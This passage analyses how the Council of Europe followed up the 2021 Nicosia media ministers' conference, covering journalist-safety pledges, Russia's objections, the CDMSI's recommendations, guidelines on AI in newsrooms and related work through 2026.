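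Replies took three to six months on average, so many alerts from 2020 were still recent when the partners counted three as resolved. Of all alerts since 2015, they had marked 18 per cent as resolved. The rate for new alerts had been just as low before 2020. At the end of 2018, less than 2 per cent of that year's alerts were resolved. The platform was meant to provide early warning and rapid response, but rapid responses had therefore been rare even before 2020.

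The resolution partly addresses Gutiérrez's objection. The ministers admitted the failure, and most of their pledges would carry out the 2016 recommendation. A national plan can turn general advice into tasks for particular authorities. But the ministers did not promise to answer alerts, which would have been a simple way to show they meant to keep the older commitment. They asked the Council of Europe to support the Platform and evaluate its effectiveness and "rapid response capacity", although that capacity depends largely on their own governments.

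The ministers also left out the more ambitious ideas from the first day. Amal Clooney, deputy chair of a panel of legal experts on media freedom, had proposed emergency visas for journalists at risk, sanctions against those who violate media freedom, and an international task force to investigate abuses. Her colleague Can Yeginsu said that even fifteen visas per state per year "would mean everything". The ministers did express support for the Media Freedom Coalition, a group of states that speak out about violations of media freedom.

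### The pandemic resolution

The fourth resolution, which the organisers had added after the first postponement, responds to emergency laws and restrictions on reporting. Hungary, whose foreign minister spoke at the opening as chair of the Committee of Ministers, had made it a crime to spread false or distorted information about the pandemic, punishable by up to five years in prison. Bulgaria's president vetoed a similar provision. A Russian court fined the radio station Echo of Moscow over an interview in which an analyst doubted the official statistics.

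The ministers pledged that any limits on speech would be proportionate, temporary and the least restrictive possible, and that governments would regularly review whether they were still necessary. They also promised to publish information about the health crisis on their own initiative and not to misuse existing laws to silence critics. Any financial support for the media had to be non-discriminatory and leave editorial independence intact. Barbara Trionfi, one of the expert speakers, told the conference that some governments had supported only media friendly to them.

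Several of these promises repeat what the Convention already required. The ministers pledged, for example, to respect Article 15, which allows a state to suspend some rights in an emergency. Only ten states had notified the Council of Europe that they were using Article 15 because of the pandemic. None had suspended Article 10, so the ordinary conditions for restricting speech applied throughout. The more useful additions are the regular reviews, the active publication of information and the condition on media aid.

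The ministers wrote that journalists should "give priority to authoritative messages" about a crisis, wording that a government could use against reporters who question its figures. But later in the resolution they said that the media's role must not be limited to fact-checking or publishing government messages.

### Russia's interpretative statement

In March 2020, most delegations rejected Russia's comments on the drafts. Russia later set out its objections in a statement, which the Council of Europe published with the adopted texts at Russia's request.

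Russia argued that a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds only the state it was made against, and that the Court is not bound by its own earlier judgments. The first point is formally correct, because Article 46 of the Convention obliges states to abide by judgments in their own cases. But the Convention itself binds every member, and the Court normally follows its earlier interpretation in similar cases against other states. The ministers relied on the Court's interpretations throughout their texts, so Russia's reading would weaken most of what they said about Article 10.

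Russia said that its law has no concept of gender and that it would read the word as "sex". It also opposed listing sexual orientation among the grounds for abuse of journalists. The ministers' wording was more cautious than the Committee of Ministers' 2016 text, which had also named gender identity and, according to the Platform's partners, had passed unanimously.

Russia also claimed that there was not enough evidence that women journalists suffer more than men. The evidence varies by type of abuse. In a 2017 survey of 940 journalists that Noorlander cited, men were more likely to report threats of force or police intimidation, while women reported sexual harassment or violence. The evidence that women suffer more is clearer for online harassment, where they were the targets in 12 of the Platform's 16 alerts in 2020.

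Russia called the Safety Platform biased and said that it tended to ignore violations against Russian and Russian-speaking journalists. Russia refused to support the Platform until this changed. The Platform's partners had published many alerts about Russian journalists, but these often concerned the conduct of Russian authorities. Russia may have meant the treatment of its media in other countries, but it gave no examples.

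Russia considered the term "other media actors" vague and said that it would apply the texts only to media professionals as defined in Russian law. The term is broad, and no binding treaty defines it. But under Russia's approach, a government could deny protection to a blogger or whistle-blower by not recognising them as a journalist.

**National action plans.** Russia said it did not need a plan because its existing laws "duly" protected journalists. The partners had counted 37 journalists killed in Russia because of their work since March 2000, and most of the killings had gone unpunished. They also counted ten journalists in detention there at the start of 2021.

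Russia was not a party to the Tromsø Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that gives people a right of access to official documents. It did not intend to join and would not help promote the treaty. Russia also rejected the Media Freedom Coalition, saying that the coalition's founders had excluded Russia and were pursuing political ends.

Russia's stated reason for supporting the texts at all was that it wanted a binding treaty that would make the internet a "common good" and set human rights rules for global internet companies. The ministers had left room for binding documents "where appropriate", and several speakers had also called for firmer rules on platforms. But Russia described only violations by private companies. It wanted stronger international obligations for them while interpreting its own obligations under the Court's case law narrowly.

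### What dissociation means

Russia stated that it "dissociates itself from the content" of the safety and pandemic resolutions. In the same statement, it said it intended to implement their relevant provisions in line with the Convention's ban on discrimination, so it is unclear how much of either text it accepted. Unlike a valid reservation to a treaty, the statement did not change Russia's legal obligations, because the resolutions created none. Russia remained bound by Article 10 for as long as it was a party to the Convention.

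The political effect was greater. The ministers could present the texts as adopted by all member states, with the passages on gender and the Platform intact. In return, Russia could answer later criticism by saying it had never agreed to write an action plan or work with the Platform. Azerbaijan and Turkey, which were also not answering the Platform's alerts, adopted the same resolutions without making such a statement.

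## What was done about the pledges, June 2021 to 2026

Under Resolution CM/Res(2011)7, the Secretary General must report to the Committee of Ministers on every conference of specialised ministers. According to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 21st meeting* (2021), the report on Nicosia had reached GR-H, the rapporteur group on human rights, by late October 2021. The Secretary General used it to set out the conference's conclusions and propose decisions to guide future work on freedom of expression.

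When the Committee of Ministers discussed that report, it named the CDMSI, which had prepared the pledges, as one of the main bodies responsible for the follow-up. The CDMSI therefore took on much of the work the ministers had asked of the Council of Europe. Governments still had to carry out their domestic pledges themselves, and in October Kleijssen told the CDMSI's Bureau that governments needed to act resolutely and in good time. The Bureau asked the secretariat for a roadmap listing the conference's decisions, how far each had been carried out and what remained to be done.

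### The review of December 2021

The secretariat presented its findings at the CDMSI's plenary in early December. The Council of Europe's *20th meeting of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)* (2021) records three groups of actions. The first were finished or would be by the end of the year. The second were recurrent, such as the chapter on freedom of expression in the Secretary General's annual report, support for the media, and cooperation with the Safety Platform. The third, including a campaign on journalists' safety and action against hate speech, needed other parts of the organisation and outside partners.

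The secretariat's first example of a finished action was CM/Rec(2020)1, on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. The Committee of Ministers had adopted it on 8 April 2020, 14 months before the conference. The secretariat also counted as finished the texts that the CDMSI's expert committees had produced in 2020 and 2021. According to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 18th meeting* (2021), the CDMSI already had preliminary drafts of three of these texts, on digital technologies, media governance and elections, in November 2020.

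This is reasonable as a checklist, since officials can point to existing guidance if ministers ask for it, but it shows little about the conference's own effect. Most of the first two groups would have been the same if Cyprus had cancelled the event in 2020. The conference could at most have influenced the final wording of the three drafts. The experts held public consultations on the drafts between June and August 2021 and revised them in September. According to the Bureau's minutes, the revisions resulted from the consultations.

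It is harder to judge how much the conference shaped the CDMSI's mandate for 2022 to 2025. The CDMSI's secretary, Artemiza-Tatiana Chisca, told the plenary that the mandate was largely consistent with the ministers' decisions and that many of them now appeared in the list of texts to be written. But according to Council of Europe minutes, the Bureau had heard before the conference that the main areas of work for those years would include AI, content moderation, disinformation, quality journalism and SLAPPs. According to the same minutes, the Committee of Ministers was to take the conference's expected conclusions into account when it decided on future committees and their resources. The ministers probably strengthened the case for work that officials already wanted to do.

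The CDMSI also agreed to mention the conference whenever it reported relevant work to the Committee of Ministers. This made the follow-up easier to trace, but it also encouraged officials to link texts to the conference even when those texts had other origins.

### From a request to guidelines on AI in newsrooms

In June 2021 the ministers asked for guidelines on AI in journalism that would help journalists, editors, platforms and software developers write codes of ethics. By December an expert committee on media resilience, MSI-RES, had a mandate to write guidelines on journalists' use of digital tools, including AI, and to collect good practices in media financing. At its first meeting, on 31 March and 1 April 2022, it elected Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, as its chair. The CDMSI adopted the committee's guidelines on 30 November 2023, and they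 appeared in print as the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the Responsible Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Journalism* (2024).

The subject had narrowed from digital tools to AI, and the text now covered large language models and generative AI, which the ministers had not mentioned. The CDMSI treated using AI in a newsroom as an editorial decision, so it held that one person, typically the editor-in-chief, should be accountable for it. It said a newsroom should begin with an actual task or problem, test a prototype, and assess the risks before and during use. These include discrimination and risks to privacy, copyright, workers and the environment.

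The CDMSI said editors should check both a system's output and how the system produces it. It considered this most important for sensitive material, subjects such as election results, and anything made with generative AI. It also said that writing professional values into code should not replace editorial control. It called for news organisations to disclose their use of AI where it might meaningfully affect people's rights or how they interpret a story, and for readers to be able to adjust or refuse personalised news and prices.

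Most small and medium-sized news organisations cannot build such systems, so much of the advice is about buying them. An annex lists questions to put to a supplier:

- What data did the supplier train the system on, and does it include copyrighted work?
- Will the supplier reuse the newsroom's own content, perhaps to develop a competing product?
- Who is liable if something goes wrong?
- Can the supplier change or end the service without notice, and can the newsroom take its training data elsewhere?

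This checklist may be the most useful result of the process for a local newspaper. The ministers had promised only research for small outlets, but the CDMSI asked governments to diversify funding for AI development, particularly for smaller and local media, without compromising their independence. It also asked governments to create conditions for open-source tools and access to training data, and saw a role for regulators in ensuring that contracts between newsrooms and technology companies are reviewed for fairness.

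The guidelines cover all five subjects that the ministers wanted in the codes. The CDMSI left the codes themselves to the media. It also adopted the guidelines in its own name, so they carry less weight than a recommendation from the Committee of Ministers.

The link to the conference is less direct in the guidelines' references. The CDMSI did not include the ministers' resolution in its list of relevant conventions, recommendations and other standards. It did list the background paper by Helberger and colleagues, noting that they wrote it for the conference. The CDMSI drew on that paper when it wrote that evidence for filter bubbles was "scarce or inconclusive". It added that people who get news through social media seem to see more diverse sources, although this diversity may harden their views. This is closer to the researchers' position than the ministers' statements about a fragmented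 public were. The mandate fits the request well enough for the ministers to deserve some credit, but the CDMSI acknowledged only the researchers' influence in its references.

### Quality journalism and Russia's exclusion

The recommendation on quality journalism took much longer to adopt, for reasons unrelated to the conference. In December 2019 every delegation in the CDMSI except Russia's tacitly approved the draft. The committee discussed Russia's written comments, left the text unchanged and sent it to the Committee of Ministers. The Council of Europe's *Draft recommendation CM/Rec(2020)… of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) was on the agenda for 25 March 2020.

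Russia then asked for the ministers' deputies to discuss the draft in person, just as the pandemic was making that difficult. The Council of Europe recorded that some governments were already using the unadopted text as inspiration for their policies. In May 2021 the CDMSI noted with regret that the matter was still open. In December, six months after the conference, the text was not on the agenda of any upcoming meeting, and the CDMSI's chair and vice-chair asked member states to support it.

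Russia ceased to be a member on 16 March 2022, three weeks after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The next day, after a 27-month delay, the Committee of Ministers adopted the text on journalism as the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)4 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2022). The same day, it adopted a recommendation on Holocaust remembrance that Russia had also blocked. Daniel Höltgen, the Secretary General's special representative on antisemitism, said the timing of the Holocaust text was no accident, according to Leblanc's *Council of Europe adopts Recommendation on Passing on Remembrance of Holocaust*. The same explanation almost certainly applies to the text on journalism, since no other delegation had opposed it in the CDMSI.

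The Committee of Ministers went further on money than the media ministers had in 2021. It encouraged governments to consider tax relief for news organisations, public funds for local news and subsidies for digital subscriptions. It also wrote that quality journalism was unlikely to survive without measures including "significant transfers of revenue" from the large platforms. In the preamble, it cited no standard later than February 2019 and did not mention the Nicosia conference. This suggests the text had changed little since 2019, so the media ministers had probably promised less than their own officials had already approved.

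### The other recommendations of 2022

On 6 April 2022 the Committee of Ministers adopted three more recommendations: CM/Rec(2022)11 on media and communication governance, CM/Rec(2022)12 on electoral communication and campaign coverage, and CM/Rec(2022)13 on the impacts of digital technologies on freedom of expression. All three passed without debate, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2022). The CDMSI's Bureau took note of them the next day (Council of Europe, *Bureau of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)*, 2022).

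They dealt with several subjects on which the ministers had asked for guidance. The first sets out principles for regulating media and platforms together. The Committee of Ministers wanted platforms to explain how they personalise news and to let users opt out or choose other forms of personalisation. The second matches the ministers' request on online campaigning, but work on it was under way well before the conference. Elda Brogi and Raphaël Kies were its rapporteurs by September 2020. In May 2021 the CDMSI discussed co-regulation of online political advertising and told the secretariat to avoid provisions so detailed that states would struggle to put them into national law.

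According to the CDMSI's AI guidelines, the Council of Europe's standards from 2018 and 2022 require platforms to give researchers data on how algorithms affect the distribution of media content. Helberger and colleagues had asked for such access in 2019, but the ministers left it out of their 2021 pledges.

The Committee of Ministers adopted a fifth recommendation, CM/Rec(2022)16 on hate speech, at its session in Turin on 20 May 2022. The CDMSI had approved the draft in December 2021 by 30 votes to two, with six abstentions. Russia protested against the vote, arguing that the Committee of Ministers needed unanimity and that the steering committees were passing their disagreement up to it. Russia was no longer a member of the Council of Europe when the recommendation was adopted.

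In June 2022 Chisca told the CDMSI that adopting all five recommendations contributed to implementing the conference's conclusions. The wording is defensible because the recommendations and the conclusions cover some of the same subjects, but work on at least four of the recommendations had begun before the ministers met.

Russia's exclusion also changed the follow-up. In December 2021 the CDMSI had elected Russian representatives to the expert committees on media resilience and on SLAPPs, but both committees first met after Russia had left. The objections in Russia's interpretative statement were no longer those of a member state, although the European Convention continued to apply to Russia's conduct until 16 September 2022.

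The pledges about platforms increasingly overlapped with European Union law. In 2022 the secretariat sent governments a questionnaire on how they were implementing the 2018 recommendation on internet intermediaries, which the ministers had cited for details of platforms' responsibilities. CDMSI members questioned the timing because the EU's Digital Services Act was about to cover much of the same subject matter. The Act is binding in EU states, so if platforms there now explain removals or handle complaints better, it is a more likely cause than the ministers' promise to develop co-regulation.

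### National plans and the safety campaign

Switzerland and the Netherlands provide the most direct evidence that the conference affected governments. In December 2021 the Swiss delegation told the CDMSI that, in light of the ministers' safety resolution, Switzerland intended to draw up a national action plan with media organisations, journalists and its Federal Media Commission. The Dutch delegation also announced a plan and said the conference had prompted it. Both governments linked their plans to the conference themselves, which is better evidence than a similarity between texts. But the plans were still only intentions, and the Netherlands already had a working programme, PersVeilig.

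Serbia's delegation told the same meeting that a working group chaired by the prime minister was proposing measures to protect journalists, but the delegation did not credit the conference for them.

The ministers had also asked for help writing such plans. The Council of Europe's guide to the 2016 recommendation covered only protection and prosecution. In 2022 the secretariat asked governments for examples of prevention and promotion. This work was useful to governments without a plan, but it came from the CDMSI's existing strategy for the 2016 recommendation.

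The Europe-wide campaign on journalists' safety is more likely to have come from the conference, because the ministers had asked for it and in December 2021 the secretariat treated it as one of their decisions still to be carried out. The Council of Europe launched the campaign, "Journalists Matter", in Riga in October 2023. National focal points, the officials who coordinate the work in each country, held their third meeting in Luxembourg on 30 April 2025. They shared news of national action plans and discussed online threats and indicators for journalists' safety, which the ministers had left out of their pledges. A conference the day before covered the prosecution of crimes against journalists.

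According to the Council of Europe, the secretariat told the CDMSI that the focal points had reported "significant progress". This was the governments' assessment of themselves. Serbia's experience before the conference showed that a plan can exist without money or the trust of journalists, so even a long list of plans would not show whether the pledge had worked.

### SLAPPs

On 5 April 2024 the Committee of Ministers adopted CM/Rec(2024)2, a recommendation on strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs). The expert committee on SLAPPs had received its mandate in late 2021. It was instructed to build on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and the 2016 recommendation on journalists' safety, and to work closely with the European Commission, which was preparing its own measures against such lawsuits.

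The media ministers deserve little of the credit, because they made no pledge about SLAPPs and the subject was already on the CDMSI Bureau's list for 2022 to 2025 before they met. In a report pending in late 2021, the Secretary General also stressed that the work was urgent and welcomed the conference's results as a guide for the organisation.

### Alerts after the conference

Agence Europe reported that in 2022, the first full year after the conference, the Safety Platform's partners published 289 alerts, 44 per cent more than in 2020. Of these, 74 concerned physical attacks and 41 the detention or imprisonment of journalists. The partners said press freedom had deteriorated continuously since the start of the war in Ukraine.

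The pledges may have made a difference despite the increase. The war created dangers that no national action plan could have removed, and the number of alerts also depends on what the partners learn about and choose to publish. Most governments would also have needed more than 18 months to write a plan, fund it and train the police. But the figures are not evidence that the pledges reduced the danger early on. A better test would compare countries that adopted plans with similar countries that did not, over several years, and would include investigations and convictions as well as alerts.

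### The AI treaty

The Council of Europe's best-known text on AI since 2021, the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, did not come from the media ministers. In May 2021 the foreign ministers had decided that a new committee would continue CAHAI's work. At its last plenary, which ended on 2 December 2021, CAHAI adopted a document on possible elements of a legal framework. The Committee of Ministers then asked the new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) to write one. The CAI was to deal with AI in general, while bodies such as the CDMSI kept working on their own fields.

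The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. For it to enter into force, five signatories had to ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Unlike anything adopted at Nicosia, the convention is legally binding once in force, but only on those that ratify it.

The two tracks overlapped in people and ideas. Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, who had chaired the CDMSI and been its liaison with CAHAI, became chair of the CAI in 2022. The CDMSI used the draft convention's definition of an AI system in its guidelines for newsrooms. The method for assessing AI's effects on human rights that Strojin described at the conference continued after CAHAI ended, under the name HUDERIA. In April 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) recorded that several observer organisations on another of its committees, CDNET, used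 HUDERIA or took inspiration from it. These links do not show that the convention resulted from the conference.

### Disinformation, online safety and the next conference

The CDMSI continued to work on subjects from the ministers' first two resolutions. Another of its expert committees, MSI-INF, had a mandate to write guidance on countering false information online through fact-checking and platform design while respecting human rights, an approach close to the ministers' own. A later expert committee, MSI-AI, worked on the implications of generative AI for freedom of expression.

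On 8 April 2026 the Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on online safety and the empowerment of users and content creators. According to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe advocates making users and creators of online content accountable*, it called for new legal frameworks that would protect people from disinformation, harassment, manipulation, unfair moderation and biased algorithms while guaranteeing freedom of expression. In 2021 the media ministers had promised binding regulation only "where appropriate". Because the new text is a recommendation, each government still decides whether to legislate. It would be difficult to isolate Nicosia's contribution, since nearly five years had passed and the EU had put binding rules for platforms into force in that time.

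The CDMSI met again from 17 to 19 June 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2026), the texts it had to finish by 2027 included a draft recommendation on media pluralism online and a guidance note on media regulators in an environment dominated by platforms. Both texts continue themes of the ministers' second resolution, although these were also standard subjects for the committee by then.

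The ministers had undertaken to meet "at regular intervals" but set no date. There is no clear sign that they have held another conference since. The Belgrade and Nicosia conferences were more than seven years apart, and a similar gap would put the next one around the beginning of 2029.
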